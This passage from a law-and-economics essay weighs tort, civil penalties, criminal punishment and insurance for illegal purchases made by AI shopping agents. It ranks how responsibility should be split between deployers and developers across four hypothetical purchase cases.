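Much of this can happen without the criminal law. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that tort law needs only limited changes to deal with harm caused by agents, because courts have long handled complicated products and uncertain causes. For example, Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American courts generally do not require proof of carelessness. A student who took tablets that the dormitory agent had bought might then have a claim against the developer without proving that anyone could have foreseen the purchase.

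Civil liability also spares unlucky people a conviction. For companies, the practical difference between civil and criminal liability may be small. Khanna reports in *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation* that earlier studies, including his own, found little evidence that corporate criminal liability deters much more than civil liability.

Many illegal purchases have no victim who could sue. Polinsky and Shavell point out that victims also will not sue if they cannot identify the person responsible, which is a reason for public enforcement. A regulator could impose civil penalties without a conviction. Criminal punishment is still necessary for people who want the goods and have little money, because neither damages nor a fine would deter them much.

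Insurance can give people nearly the same incentives as a fine and also deal with the shell company. In the worked example, an insurer covering a deployer's full liability would charge about $4,000 a year if only the filter were running and about $500 if the deployer also checked orders. The $3,500 difference is more than the $3,000 cost of checking, so he would check. This works only if the insurer can tell whether he does. If it charges everyone the same, he will stop checking, and the insurance will weaken the deterrent. Admati and her co-authors make a similar complaint about insurance that shields company executives from penalties.

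Insurers can set accurate terms more easily for a developer than for a household, because they can test the developer's filter and study a large number of orders. But insurance should not cover deliberate crimes, and courts in many places refuse to enforce policies that pay criminal fines.

### Who should answer for each purchase

The table ranks three ways of placing responsibility in the four test purchases by how well they would prevent illegal purchases at a reasonable cost. Under shared responsibility, the deployer and the developer each answer for their own precautions. In every case, a marketplace or payment company should also be responsible if it keeps serving a seller after a specific warning, since it can then stop many purchases at very little cost.

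| Purchase | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Deployer alone | Shared | Developer alone |
| Random | Deployer alone | Shared | Developer alone |
| Cheap medicine | Developer alone | Shared | Deployer alone |
| Dormitory | Shared | Developer alone | Deployer alone |

When the deployer tells the agent to buy ecstasy, he has no wish to check the purchase, and only a penalty aimed at him will change his mind. A filter would help only a little, because he could visit the drug market himself. This ranking assumes that the developer did not build the agent for buying drugs.

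The deployer in the random purchase could easily have prevented it by choosing a different market or excluding its drug listings. A rule that requires knowledge for liability gives him no reason to do either, so the ranking depends on a broader rule, like the Swiss or British one.

For the cheap-medicine purchase, the developer's filter is the best precaution, as long as one packet of tablets causes less than about $42,900 of harm. The householder should not have to check every order, but she should remain responsible if she discovers what the tablets are and keeps them. A civil penalty on the developer would be enough, and it should account for lawful prescriptions that the filter blocks.

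The dormitory purchase is the hardest to rank because nobody could have foreseen it, and a penalty can't encourage people to prevent a particular event they can't imagine. It can encourage general precautions, such as having a person approve any purchase from a new seller. These precautions are more worthwhile for a building full of students, where a bad batch of tablets could kill someone, than for a single household. The developer should also have to pay damages or carry insurance for any harm that still occurs, but nobody should be convicted unless they neglected a duty to supervise the agent.

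These rankings assume the developer is a company that can pay and still has some control over the agent. A volunteer who published the software for free may have no money, no logs and no way to update other people's copies. Fining him would mostly discourage publication, so responsibility would have to move towards whoever runs the agent. The ranking for cheap medicine would also change for a larger buyer. If the hotel group's agent orders 2,000 packets of zolpidem and each does more than about $21 of harm, the order passes the $42,900 threshold, and the group should be checking its agent's orders as well.
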